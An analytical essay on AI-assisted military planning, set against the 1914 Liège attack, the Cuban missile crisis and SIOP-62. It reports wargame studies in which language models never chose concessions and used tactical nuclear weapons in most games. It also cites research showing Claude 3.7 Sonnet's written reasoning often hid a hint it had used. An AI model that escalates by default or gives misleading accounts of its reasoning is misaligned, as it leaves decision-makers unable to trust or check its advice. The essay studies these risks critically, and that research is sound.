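Some staffs limit the danger of anchoring by keeping AI out of the step where they invent options. Three officers of a 101st Airborne Division brigade described this approach for the Modern War Institute. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their planners worked out the concept at a map with the commander. A plans officer then explained it aloud for 20 minutes while software transcribed him, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The brigade produced three full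 orders this way, each in about 23 hours. Its officers caught wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate their advance) and march times off by up to an hour. They credit AI with giving the commander more time to think. The exercise had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the approach made the concepts better or more varied.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model most at the start of planning, while gathering ideas. They also used it more when working outside their specialty. An artillery officer assigned to plan supplies, for instance, was keen to consult it, while experts working in their own field often found its answers redundant. The students therefore relied on the model most at the stage when a first idea can most strongly anchor later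 thinking, and on subjects where they were least able to spot its mistakes.

### Do the models lean toward attack?

Human staffs may prefer offensive plans for motives such as prestige and dislike of uncertainty. There is no obvious reason for a language model to have these motives, but it may still favor offensive plans because it learns from what people have written about war and its users often give it missions that call for an attack.

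Payne's tournament is the most detailed test of how recent models behave in a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a list of 30 actions, which ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Eight of the actions were concessions, the mildest described as minimal, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The most accommodating choice the models made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of all choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

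Earlier studies had broadly similar results. As Payne recounts, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. On 1 July 2025, students at the War College also ended up with a much less aggressive policy than Donovan first recommended. The models in the 2024 studies are now well out of date, and even those in Payne's tournament have successors.

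A reasonable criticism is that these results reflect the scenarios more than the models. Payne's games all produced a winner, and some scenarios included the statement that an opportunity might not come again. Claude repeated this phrase when explaining why it had to press its advantage. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable. No people played the same games, so there is no way to know how many concessions humans would have made.

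Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. Payne scores actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation escalated a less severe action that it had chosen. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of each deadline from that of the scenario it was part of.

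The evidence is therefore too weak to say that language models generally prefer to attack, and GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games is evidence that they don't. The lack of concessions is harder to explain by the scenarios alone, since the models made none in any type of crisis, including the quiet game in which GPT-5.2 slowly lost territory to its own copy for 40 turns. Payne suggests that training may have made the models less able to give way than to escalate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A model will probably offer a headquarters milder and harsher forms of pressure but leave out the option of giving something up.

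It is somewhat worrying that a scenario's wording can have such large effects, because staffs have to describe a crisis to the software in some way, and real crises come with deadlines and warnings about closing opportunities. The software around a model can also favor attack without anyone intending it. COA-GPT's published instructions contained only two commands, both forms of attack. One sent a unit to a point on the map to fight anything it met on the way, and the other sent it after a particular enemy unit. The instructions mentioned defense and withdrawal as doctrine but had no separate commands for them, so to hold a position, the model would have had to order a unit to attack toward the place where it already stood.

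The scoring worked the same way. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and ten for each enemy unit destroyed, and it lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed. If all 16 units crossed, destroyed ten enemy units and lost eight of their own, the plan would score 160 + 100 − 80, or 180. A force that stayed on its own side and never fought would score zero. This was acceptable for testing how well software plans an attack, but if a staff used the same scoring to choose between attacking and waiting, it would favor attacking.

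### Making the options differ

The most direct remedy is to require that the courses of action include waiting. To make waiting a real option, the staff has to give each unit a task, work out how long it can stay supplied, and state what would end the wait. It also needs a way to score the benefit of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders value avoiding the war at 1,000 points on the scale above, and that one more day of talks has a 10 percent chance of preventing it. Waiting a day then gains 100 points. If the delay lowers the expected score of a later attack from 180 to 140, it loses only 40, so waiting is the better choice. In a real crisis, officials would argue about all of these numbers, but the argument would be about the chance that talks succeed, which ministers can judge at least as well as their generals.

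COA-GPT's instructions told the model that each course of action must differ significantly from the others. But the request that Goecks and Waytowich published asks for a single course of action, so the model had no others to compare it with. Asking for several options in one request would let the model apply that instruction. Changing the wording of the request can also help. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers together with a probability for each one. In creative writing, this increased the variety of the answers by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking directly. The gain may not be as large for military plans.

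A staff can also vary the problem. It might ask for one plan that keeps every unit on its own side of the river, another that uses no air strikes, and a third that commanders could still call off after a day. Since deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior so much, the staff could compare its answers to the same request with and without a deadline. It could then sort the options into groups and show the commander one from each. In the example of ten options, this would raise the effective number from 1.9 to 3 without any new drafting. People who know what the political leaders care about should choose the groups, or the commander may again receive four options involving bridges.

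The order of work also matters. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they put it to a model. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points at which the team has to compare its own work with the model's. Officers could follow both recommendations by writing their own options first, so the model's could not anchor them, and then checking the model's list for anything they had missed. This takes longer than asking the software straight away, so it loses some of the time savings that officials praise.

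Staffs that are required to offer varied options can fill the list with ones nobody would choose. An officer who favors an attack can satisfy a rule requiring a waiting option by proposing a wait that leaves the troops exposed and short of fuel. Software makes such an option easier to produce and gives it the same polished look as the others. One safeguard is to have a different team develop the waiting option and argue for it, using the same model and simulation. If the option still does badly, the commander at least knows that the people who developed it were trying to make it work.

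## Political leaders' ignorance of war plans and the attack on Liège

To compare attacking with waiting, a leader has to know how long he can wait under the war plan. In August 1914, Germany's plan allowed less than three days after mobilization because it called for a surprise attack on Liège, a fortified Belgian city. The German Chancellor probably did not know about this deadline until the crisis was almost over.

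### Why the army wanted Liège at once

The Open University points out that once Moltke had dropped the eastern plan, Germany had to begin any European war, whatever its cause, by marching into its neutral western neighbors. Schlieffen had planned to cross a corner of the Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke decided to leave the Dutch alone, partly so that Germany could still import goods through a neutral country in a long war. Two armies with some 600,000 men therefore had to pass through a gap about 20 kilometers wide between the Dutch border and the hills of the Ardennes. Liège stood in that gap, and the armies needed its railway junction, bridges and tunnels.

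Twelve forts surrounded Liège, with mostly open ground between them in peacetime. If Belgium had time to prepare, its troops would dig trenches there and its engineers would mine the bridges. In a prewar paper that Van Evera quotes, Moltke wrote that the army had to attack "before the areas between the forts are fortified". The Germans could not wait for their reservists. According to *August 3, 1914*, part of an online day-by-day account of the invasion, they attacked at peacetime strength, roughly half of what they would have had after mobilizing.

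The Kaiser signed the mobilization order at about 5 p.m. on 1 August, and the troops were due to cross the Belgian border at 9 a.m. on 4 August, 64 hours later. The main deployment began only on the evening of 6 August and lasted until about 15 August. Without the early attack on Liège, Germany could have assembled its armies behind the frontier while diplomats talked for up to two weeks, although its generals would have hated the delay. Van Evera calls the German scheme a "mobilization and attack" plan because the other powers could mobilize without attacking anyone.

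General Otto von Emmich, who commanded the force, told his troops not to cross the border without a written order. This gave the army a last chance to stop, but by then the government did not intend to. Belgium had rejected a German demand for free passage, and on the night of 3 August its engineers began blowing up bridges and railway tunnels. Their dynamite was old and weak, and they needed two attempts to destroy the main bridge at Visé, north of Liège.

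The first assault, on the night of 5 August, failed in most places. Erich Ludendorff, then a staff officer, took over a brigade that got between the forts, and he entered the city on the 7th. The Belgian commander, Gérard Leman, had received very different estimates of how much German cavalry was behind him. *August 7, 1914* recounts that he sent his field troops to join the main army and kept only the fortress garrison. The last forts fell to heavy howitzers by 16 August. Van Evera notes that this was slower than the planners had hoped, but quick enough for the advance into France. After the city fell, Bethmann praised the Belgians' "heroic" stand and asked again for free passage, according to *Germany's Renewed Request for Free Passage through Belgium, and the Belgian Response*. Belgium refused again.

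### What the Chancellor and the Kaiser knew

The General Staff had worked out the attack on Liège in 1911. In the usual account, Bethmann heard of it only on 31 July 1914, and the staff never told the Kaiser. Van Evera writes more cautiously that Bethmann, the navy chief Alfred von Tirpitz and "possibly even the Kaiser" were unaware of the plan, and he gives no date for when they found out. *August 3, 1914* states that only the General Staff knew and that it took particular care to keep the secret from the Kaiser, who gossiped. Bethmann's ignorance seems well established, but the day he learned of the plan and the claim about the Kaiser are less certain.

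Both men did know that the army would go through Belgium. The Kaiser had told the Belgian king as early as 1904 that he would expect passage for his troops. Moltke drafted the demand to Belgium on 26 July 1914, and the Foreign Office sent it to Brussels in a sealed envelope on the 29th. That evening Bethmann asked the British ambassador to promise neutrality but would not promise to stay out of Belgium. Tirpitz later complained that the diplomats had given Britain and Belgium several days' warning.

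The civilians did not know when the attack would begin. A chancellor who knew about the planned invasion of Belgium but not the attack on Liège could reasonably imagine mobilizing, negotiating for a week while trains moved the troops, and invading only if the talks failed.

It is harder to say what Bethmann would have done if he had known about the plan to attack Liège. On 1 August he objected to the army's entry into Luxembourg, and the Kaiser stopped it for a few hours, so the civilians could interfere with an early step when they heard about it in time. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes how President Raymond Poincaré kept the French army ten kilometers behind the border so that no stray patrol could make France look like the aggressor. Bethmann could not have set such a limit on an attack he had never heard of. But he had accepted the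 invasion of Belgium, and Moltke would have told him that it could not succeed without Liège. If Bethmann had known earlier, he might have warned other governments how little time they had, or held back mobilization for longer, but he probably would not have rejected the plan.

### Mobilization as a threat that leaders could withdraw

If leaders did not know how soon Germany would attack, they could treat mobilization as a strong threat they could still withdraw. Luigi Albertini, an Italian journalist who wrote a three-volume history of the crisis, thought most of them saw it this way. In a passage Van Evera quotes, he wrote that Europe's leaders "had no knowledge of what mobilization actually was" and saw it as an expensive measure that need not end in war.

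Van Evera applies this mainly to the British. He argues that they did not realize German mobilization would start a war, so they did little to keep Russia from mobilizing first and worked on schemes that assumed talks could continue afterward. Grey later wrote that he had considered Russian and French mobilization a reasonable precaution. The Germans did little to correct him. Bethmann did not explain in his ultimatum to Russia that German mobilization meant war, and Sazonov got the impression from German officials that it did not.

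Van Evera suspects that the army hid the plan to attack Liège from civilian leaders, who then hid its consequences from the rest of Europe. He admits that this is a guess, and it is hard to see how the civilians could have hidden the consequences of an attack they had not heard about.

In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991), Trachtenberg argued instead that statesmen understood that German mobilization meant war, and that the Russians ordered general mobilization because they already thought war was unavoidable. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, he wrote that the Russians, "like everyone else", knew how fast matters could escalate once Germany responded. A Russian document of November 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while the army got ready. This advice makes sense only if its writers expected the enemy to act on noticing the preparations.

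The diplomatic record gives Trachtenberg a good deal of support. On 25 July the British ambassador in St. Petersburg warned Sazonov that if Russia mobilized, Germany would probably declare war at once, and he reported the conversation to London. The next day Bethmann told the German ambassador there that German mobilization would mean war. On 29 July Moltke explained in a memorandum for Bethmann how one mobilization would lead to another until they ended in a European war, though he did not mention Liège. Van Evera himself quotes Bethmann as saying that if Russia mobilized, "we have to strike immediately" to have any chance of winning.

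Some evidence points the other way. On 27 July Jagow told the British and French ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south, but two days later he told the Russians that it would. On 1 August the Tsar telegraphed the Kaiser that he understood why Germany had to mobilize, but wanted a guarantee that this did not mean war. He would hardly have asked for one if he had been sure whether mobilization meant war.

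Trachtenberg has the better case about Russia and Germany, whose leaders had heard repeatedly that German mobilization would lead to war. He also observes that blaming military schedules for overwhelming the politicians excuses them. The same caution applies to Grey's recollection, which he published after the war. Albertini's argument is stronger if limited to timing, since nobody outside the German army knew that the first attack would come on the third day.

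Even this ignorance had a limited effect. It cannot explain why Russia mobilized on 30 July, because Russian ministers expected a German attack whether or not it began at Liège. It may explain why people in London still thought on 31 July that there was time for another proposal. But Germany declared war on Russia on the evening of 1 August, more than two days before its troops were due to enter Belgium, so mediation had little chance even in the 64 hours the plan left.

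### Why leaders did not know

Secrecy best explains why political leaders did not know about the plan to attack Liège. The attack depended on surprise, and even the units that carried it out learned of their task late. A chancellor who asked more questions would still have needed someone to tell him about the plan. A government can prevent such ignorance only by deciding in advance who is entitled to know, for example by requiring the chancellor's approval for any plan that sends troops across a border within a week of mobilization.

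Bethmann also seems not to have asked much. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, a reprint of a 1969 article) quotes the diary of Bethmann's assistant Kurt Riezler, who wrote that the Chancellor had "absolutely no talent for dealing with the military" or for getting information out of them. Historians have disputed whether Riezler later rewrote his entries for July 1914, but the remark fits Bethmann's memoirs, in which he recalled that in all his years in office there had been no war council at which politicians took part in the military debate.

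Bethmann therefore received the generals' conclusions without their reasoning. In 1918 he said that the military had told him war was "still possible without defeat, but not in two years". Yet Trachtenberg, citing the historian Stig Förster, reports that some prewar General Staff studies had found the plan's main goal, surrounding and destroying the French army, "absolutely unachievable". If Bethmann had asked exactly how Germany would win, he might have heard about these studies.

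Other leaders had the information, or could easily have obtained it, but did not know what it implied. The red posters surprised Sazonov, for example, although any Russian officer could have told him that a call-up needs public notices. Technical detail could also have hidden the attack on Liège. One of the first battalions to leave for the attack traveled to Aachen in two trains on the night of 2 August. Even a chancellor who had the full railway timetable might not have noticed two trains among more than 20,000.

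### Reading a plan held in software

Keeping a war plan in software might make secrecy more misleading. A planning system normally answers from the files the user has permission to open. Suppose the German staff had kept the attack on Liège in a restricted file, and Bethmann had asked such a system when German troops would first enter Belgium. He might have received a date in mid-August, with no sign that anything was missing. In 1914 he at least knew that he had not seen the plan. A safer system would warn him that the plan contained restricted steps before that date, even if it could not show them.

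Software makes asking easier, because a minister can question it at any hour without having to impress a general, but he still has to think of the right question. A minister who knew about the march through Belgium might ask how many corps would take part and never ask what was planned for the third day. Governments could choose a few questions in peacetime and have the software answer them again whenever the plan changes: when troops first enter another country, when they first open fire, and how late an order to stop would still reach them.

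The last of these can be calculated. If step s begins at time t(s), and a halt order takes r(s) to reach the units involved, then the latest time to send the order is

T = the smallest value of t(s) − r(s) among the steps that nobody can undo

If the crossing into Belgium was the first of these steps and a halt order took six hours to reach every brigade, the government had until 3 a.m. on 4 August to send the order.

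This also makes a very large plan easier to read. A plan with ten decision points and three choices at each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible paths. An official who spent one minute on each would need about 984 hours, or 123 eight-hour working days. Software could calculate T for every path and list the paths with the earliest T first. If all the paths began with Liège, they would share the same deadline, and the official would need to read only one line. Thousands of branches seriously hinder understanding only if their early steps differ.

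People still have to judge which steps are irreversible. Troops can sometimes pull back across a border, as they did in Luxembourg, and an army can send its reservists home. Mobilization was dangerous in 1914 mainly because of how other governments would respond. A search of Russia's plan would not have found the attack on Liège, because it was in Germany's plan. A simulation in St. Petersburg or London would have included the attack only if someone there had guessed it.

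It also matters whether the software searches the plan itself or a language model describes it. Officers can check a list of steps and times against the orders, but a model's explanation of why it included a step is harder to check. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to quiz questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. That model is now old, and a quiz is much simpler than a war plan, but officials should not assume that an explanation in plain English gives the real reason for a step.

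There is very little evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether officials can understand machine-made plans. The Air Force's trials did not test this, and the nearest examples involve military officers. The Army War College team was slow to see the flaw in its AI-written plan, while the 101st Airborne brigade caught even small errors in its AI-drafted orders, probably because its officers had worked out the concept themselves. A minister's position would usually be closer to the War College team's.

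Testing this directly would not be difficult. Researchers could give officials a long plan containing one irreversible early step, and have half of them read it while the other half use software to ask questions about it. They could then ask everyone to identify the step and the last hour at which it could be stopped.

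## Military routines in the Cuban missile crisis

Unlike Bethmann, President John F. Kennedy knew a great deal about his forces' plans and kept asking about them. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, an unarmed high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) explains that historians now give more weight to miscalculation and luck than early accounts did, which credited brilliant crisis management. Part of the luck was that several military routines went wrong without starting a war.

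### Missile sites that analysts could recognize

Khrushchev wanted to keep the missiles secret until they were ready, but Soviet troops laid out their sites in Cuba much as they did at home. An anti-aircraft missile site usually had six launchers in a ring around a radar, with roads joining them. A site photographed on 29 August had what the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, calls the "characteristic star-shaped deployment pattern". The layout let one radar guide missiles from every launcher, and crews who had trained on it could set up quickly. The sites for the larger missiles also followed standard designs. CIA analysts could compare the photographs with a Soviet manual supplied by Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel who spied for the West.

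Allison treated the sites as a clear case of an organization doing abroad what it did at home. The troops had a tight schedule and one design that they knew would work, but they could depart from the routine. In the transcript of Kennedy's meeting on 23 October, edited by Zelikow and May, officials tell him that the previous day's photographs show "extensive camouflage" and that three missiles have disappeared from one site. The crews had therefore begun hiding their equipment before Kennedy's speech on the evening of 22 October, though more than a week too late.

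The danger for Khrushchev was early discovery, but this routine may have been fortunate for everyone else because it gave Kennedy a week to consider his response in private. He and his advisers first leaned toward an air strike and chose the blockade only after several days.

### The quarantine line

The Navy placed twelve destroyers on an arc 500 nautical miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, beyond the reach of Cuban aircraft. Attorney General Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that his brother, the President, ordered the line moved in from 800 miles to 500 on the evening of 23 October, to give Khrushchev more time. Allison found that the line had not moved by 25 October. He concluded that the Navy had resisted the order, and that the President then had to let Soviet ships through.

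Later research has removed most of the support for this story. Dan Caldwell re-examined it in a 1978 research note, using the positions of eleven ships. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, found that only five of those ships had stations on the line, and that ships often left their stations to refuel or follow a vessel. Navy orders and reports show that the line began at 500 miles and stayed there until 30 October. The *Vinnitsa*, the tanker that Allison thought Kennedy had let through, was already well inside the line when the quarantine began.

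Bouchard thinks Kennedy asked Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, to delay the first boardings and suggested moving the line as one way to do it. Moving it 200 miles closer to Cuba would have given a ship sailing at 15 knots about 13 more hours. Instead, the Navy could follow Soviet ships farther out but would board none until they reached the 500-mile arc. This reconstruction relies partly on accounts from naval officers, who had reason to deny disobeying a president, but the evidence for the line's position is from 1962.

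Robert Kennedy's memoir is also the source of the well-known claim that the President ordered American missiles out of Turkey before the crisis and officials ignored him. The written directive of August 1962 was only for a study. Such corrections weaken the evidence that the Navy or the State Department defied the President, but not Allison's broader point that leaders depend on existing procedures. Bernstein argues more broadly that even the revised edition of Allison's book fails to explain the crisis.

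McNamara's dispute with Admiral George Anderson, the Navy's chief, is much better documented. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) places it in the Navy's operations room at about 8:15 p.m. on 23 October. McNamara wanted to know exactly how the Navy would stop the first Soviet ship. Anderson thought established procedure covered this. By custom, a warship hailed a suspect vessel and could fire to disable it if it refused to stop. A captain far from home needed such a procedure, and the Navy saw no reason to change one that had worked for generations.

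A captain could do everything correctly and still disable a Soviet ship carrying baby food. McNamara had told Kennedy that morning that disabling a ship with no weapons aboard would be a bad start. The next day he required captains to report contact with a Soviet ship before taking any action, so that Anderson could consult him. When the tanker *Bucharest* reached the quarantine line on 25 October, Kennedy's advisers chose to let it pass.

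### A stray aircraft and a scheduled test

On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect dust from Soviet nuclear tests. The Air Force made such flights regularly. They had nothing to do with Cuba, so nobody thought to cancel this one. The northern lights hid the stars that Maultsby needed to navigate, and he strayed over far eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to escort him home. The political scientist Scott Sagan writes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because their squadron was on alert.

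McNamara was meeting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, when the Air Force chief learned that Maultsby's U-2 was missing. The U.S. State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* records that McNamara left at 1:41 p.m. to tell the secretary of state. Maultsby got home, but he had flown over Soviet territory on the most dangerous day of the crisis. Khrushchev complained afterward that the Soviets could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

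Sagan also found that a missile test had gone ahead at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts from his book that an Atlas intercontinental missile was ready for a test launch when American forces went on higher alert. The base put nuclear warheads on its other test missiles, but nobody told it to stop the scheduled launch, and the Atlas flew out over the Pacific early on 26 October. Soviet observers who knew about the armed missiles might have mistaken it for the first missile of an attack, but the Soviet Union had no satellites that could detect a launch, so an instant reaction was unlikely.

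Officials did notice another launch, that of a Thor-Delta rocket due to leave Cape Canaveral on 24 October on a course toward the Soviet Union. A senior diplomat objected to the timing, so the Pentagon postponed it. The rocket went up on 27 October, a much worse day, and nobody seems to have asked whether the new date was any safer.

In another of Sagan's cases, on the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights and stopped them. Sagan argues that large organizations will have some such accidents however careful people are, because their parts affect one another quickly and in ways nobody has foreseen. Extra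 safety devices can add to the problem, as the alarm did at Volk Field.

### Routines that worked, and the risks of close control

Most routines worked. Sixty-two ships served in the blockade force at one time or another, and all sixteen Soviet freighters suspected of carrying military cargo to Cuba turned back. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1963 article *rx naval quarantine* compared the operation to a textbook blockade. Nobody could have invented a blockade of that size in two days, which supports Bendor and Hammond's defense of routines.

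Close political control also created risks. Bouchard notes that Kennedy and McNamara used telephones and voice radio to direct operations already covered by written rules, and rarely made clear which decisions they were taking away from commanders. A captain might act on authority that McNamara thought he had kept, or not know that McNamara expected him to call.

One of the most dangerous procedures of the crisis was a new one, the use of practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. On 23 October Kennedy forbade using depth-charge attacks to force them to surface, but after talking to McNamara he allowed practice charges, which were unlikely to damage a submarine. The United States sent other governments a message explaining the signal, but the Soviet crews apparently never received it. On 27 October American ships dropped practice charges around the submarine B-59, not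 knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo.

In the usual account, three officers aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 had to agree before firing its nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov refused. He was aboard as the flotilla's chief of staff, so on the other submarines only two officers would have had to agree. This account depends heavily on one crew member's recollection, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that the crew came close to firing. If it is accurate, a rule requiring agreement prevented a nuclear attack. Such a rule works only if the people involved can reach different judgments, so three copies of one AI model would be a much poorer safeguard.

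### The reprisal that Kennedy withheld

On 23 October Kennedy's advisers agreed on what to do if a missile in Cuba shot down a U-2. Strategic Air Command, which flew the planes, would track each flight minute by minute and could report a loss within about 15 minutes. Eight aircraft stood ready to destroy the missile site within two hours of the loss, so that Washington could announce the loss and the strike at almost the same time. In Zelikow and May's transcript, one participant thinks it "highly unlikely" that they will identify the site that fired, but nobody treats this as a reason to change the plan.

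The plan still left the decision to Kennedy. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), he expected a recommendation to retaliate at once against the most likely site. McNamara could decide in his place only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence of "hostile Cuban action" was very clear. Bouchard points out that this was effectively an order not to return fire for everyone below McNamara, and that it was the most restrictive rule of the crisis.

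Between about 11 a.m. and noon on 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The news traveled much more slowly than the planners had assumed. At 2:03 p.m. the Joint Chiefs heard only that the U-2 was 30 to 40 minutes overdue. Kennedy's advisers learned late that afternoon that it had been shot down. One asked whether they could attack the missile site that evening, and McNamara said it was too late.

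McNamara wanted to strike at dawn, as did General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who reminded Kennedy of the earlier agreement, according to History News Network. Kennedy first wanted to know whether Havana admitted shooting the plane down. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) reports that at 9 p.m. he said he would attack the anti-aircraft sites if anyone fired on the next day's flights, but only once he knew how the United Nations' talks with the Soviets had gone. Bundy wrote in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* that the decision would also wait for Khrushchev's answer to Kennedy's latest letter.

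The service chiefs did not want the limited strike either. When Taylor asked them about it that evening, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said, "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." General Earle Wheeler of the Army feared that Khrushchev might fire a missile in return. Taylor protested that they had all recommended retaliation on 23 October, although the official who took notes from the transcripts in 1976 marked this claim as inaccurate. The chiefs disliked small strikes, but they had just recommended a full-scale air attack no later than 29 October, followed by an invasion. On 16 October they had even preferred doing nothing to bombing only the medium-range missiles, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*.

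Kennedy could still use the threat of a reprisal. According to *Dobrynin’s Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), the president's brother told the Soviet ambassador that night that the military wanted to "respond to fire with fire" and that the government would have to do so. Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms the next morning.

### What an automated reprisal would have done

If software had controlled the reprisal and could have launched it without Kennedy's approval, its designers would have had to turn the terms of 23 October into exact conditions. Small differences in wording would have changed the result.

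If a two-hour clock had started when the missile hit, the aircraft would have destroyed the site by about 2 p.m., before the Joint Chiefs heard that the U-2 was late. The same software might have reported the loss immediately, giving Kennedy most of the two hours to intervene. But he would have had to stop an attack already under way, while in reality he only had to withhold approval.

Stricter software might have waited for proof before ordering an attack. By about 6 p.m. on 27 October, an intercepted message indicated that the Cubans had recovered the wreckage and the pilot's body. An attack ordered on that evidence for first light on 28 October would have hit the site about three hours before Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance.

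The phrase "hostile Cuban action" would have caused a different problem, because Soviet crews operated the site. Software that applied the phrase literally might not have attacked, although Kennedy's advisers thought a Soviet attack more serious than a Cuban one. It would have attacked if its designers had defined the phrase to include any missile fired from Cuba. In 1962 people could leave the wording vague because they expected to discuss the case when it arose.

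Better sensors would not have made the software act as Kennedy did. Bouchard considers that the loss clearly met the criteria for retaliation. Kennedy waited because Khrushchev had proposed a settlement on 26 October and the American reply went out only on the evening of the 27th. Nobody drafting the conditions on 23 October knew that either letter would be written. Designers could have programmed the software to hold back while a letter was unanswered, but the Soviets could then have kept writing letters while shooting down more planes. Kennedy could judge whether this particular offer was worth the risk of waiting one more day.

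He did so without knowing that Soviet generals in Cuba had ordered the shot without Moscow's permission. Their forces also had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about. An attack on the site would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have led those generals to act on their own again. It might not have led to war, though, because Khrushchev was already looking for a way out and had reason to fear losing control of his forces.

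The best argument for an automatic reprisal is that an enemy who knows retaliation is certain will not shoot. But Kennedy's advisers agreed on 23 October not to say what they would do if a U-2 was lost, and a secret automatic reprisal could not have deterred the Soviets. If Washington had announced one in advance, holding back would have damaged the credibility of its other threats.

Software that only proposed the strike would have left Kennedy free to refuse, but it would have made refusing harder. If it had found the site and matched aircraft to it within minutes, as Maven can, the strike could have been ready well before dark. Kennedy would then have had to reject a finished plan that McNamara and Taylor both supported, and he could not have used nightfall as a reason to wait.

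## Nuclear war plans and automated retaliation

Kennedy could put off the air strike of 27 October because it was small and had no deadline. The American plan for general nuclear war, by contrast, combined the bombers and missiles of several commands into one enormous attack, and a president might have had only minutes to order it after a Soviet launch. This shortage of time is also the main argument for automating nuclear retaliation.

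### Targets and weapons in one plan

In the 1950s each major American command wrote its own nuclear plan. By March 1960 about half of the scheduled targets belonged to Strategic Air Command and the rest to other commanders, and two or more commanders often wanted to hit the same target. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) replaced these plans with one list of targets and one timetable. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect on 15 April 1961, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented it to President Kennedy that September. In 1987 Scott Sagan published the text of the briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961).

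The planners started with more than 80,000 potential targets and reduced them to 3,729 installations. One weapon could destroy several neighboring installations, so they needed only 1,060 aiming points. They then assigned weapons to each point until the chance that at least one would arrive was high enough. President Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75 percent. If each weapon has an even chance of arriving, two weapons meet that minimum, but reaching 95 percent takes five. With every unit ready, the force had 3,267 weapons on 2,244 aircraft and missiles, or about three weapons for each aiming point.

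The weapons also depended on one another. The first to strike would destroy air defenses at the edge of Soviet territory, and bombers would follow through the gaps, attacking more defenses as they went. Suppose a bomber has a 60 percent chance of getting through a cleared corridor and a 30 percent chance against intact defenses. If two bombers use the corridor, the chance that at least one gets through is 84 percent. Without the corridor, that chance is only 76 percent even with four bombers. Leaving out one group of targets could therefore double the force needed for another, and the planners had no spare weapons. They had already assigned targets to missiles that were due to enter service later in the year.

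The plan had 14 options, which differed mainly in how long the forces had been preparing. Option 1 launched the 1,004 aircraft and missiles on alert, Option 7 launched the 1,658 that would be ready after six hours, and Option 14 launched the full force after at least 14 hours. All of them began a general nuclear war, so the plan gave a president no choice about what kind of war to fight.

### The case against leaving parts out

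Kennedy could withhold strikes on any or all of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, except for strikes on their defenses. He could also, in principle, order the forces to spare cities. But Lemnitzer warned that carrying out only part of the plan meant accepting "certain grave risks".

According to the briefing, the staff could not effectively rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out. Most of the weapons held back might not survive long enough to be used. The Soviets might not recognize a limited attack, because about 800 of the aiming points were military and many of these were near cities. Fallout would kill many millions in any case. Too many options might also confuse crews whose headquarters and communications the enemy had already hit.

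Software could have answered the objection about reworking the plan by recalculating routes and arrival times faster, but it could not have protected bombers on their runways or kept fallout away from cities. The argument that the Soviets could not recognize a limited attack was also partly circular. An attack on 800 military targets would look like a general war because it was nearly as large as one, but an attack on five targets would be far smaller. The officers had good reasons not to cut pieces out of this plan, but those reasons did not rule out a smaller one.

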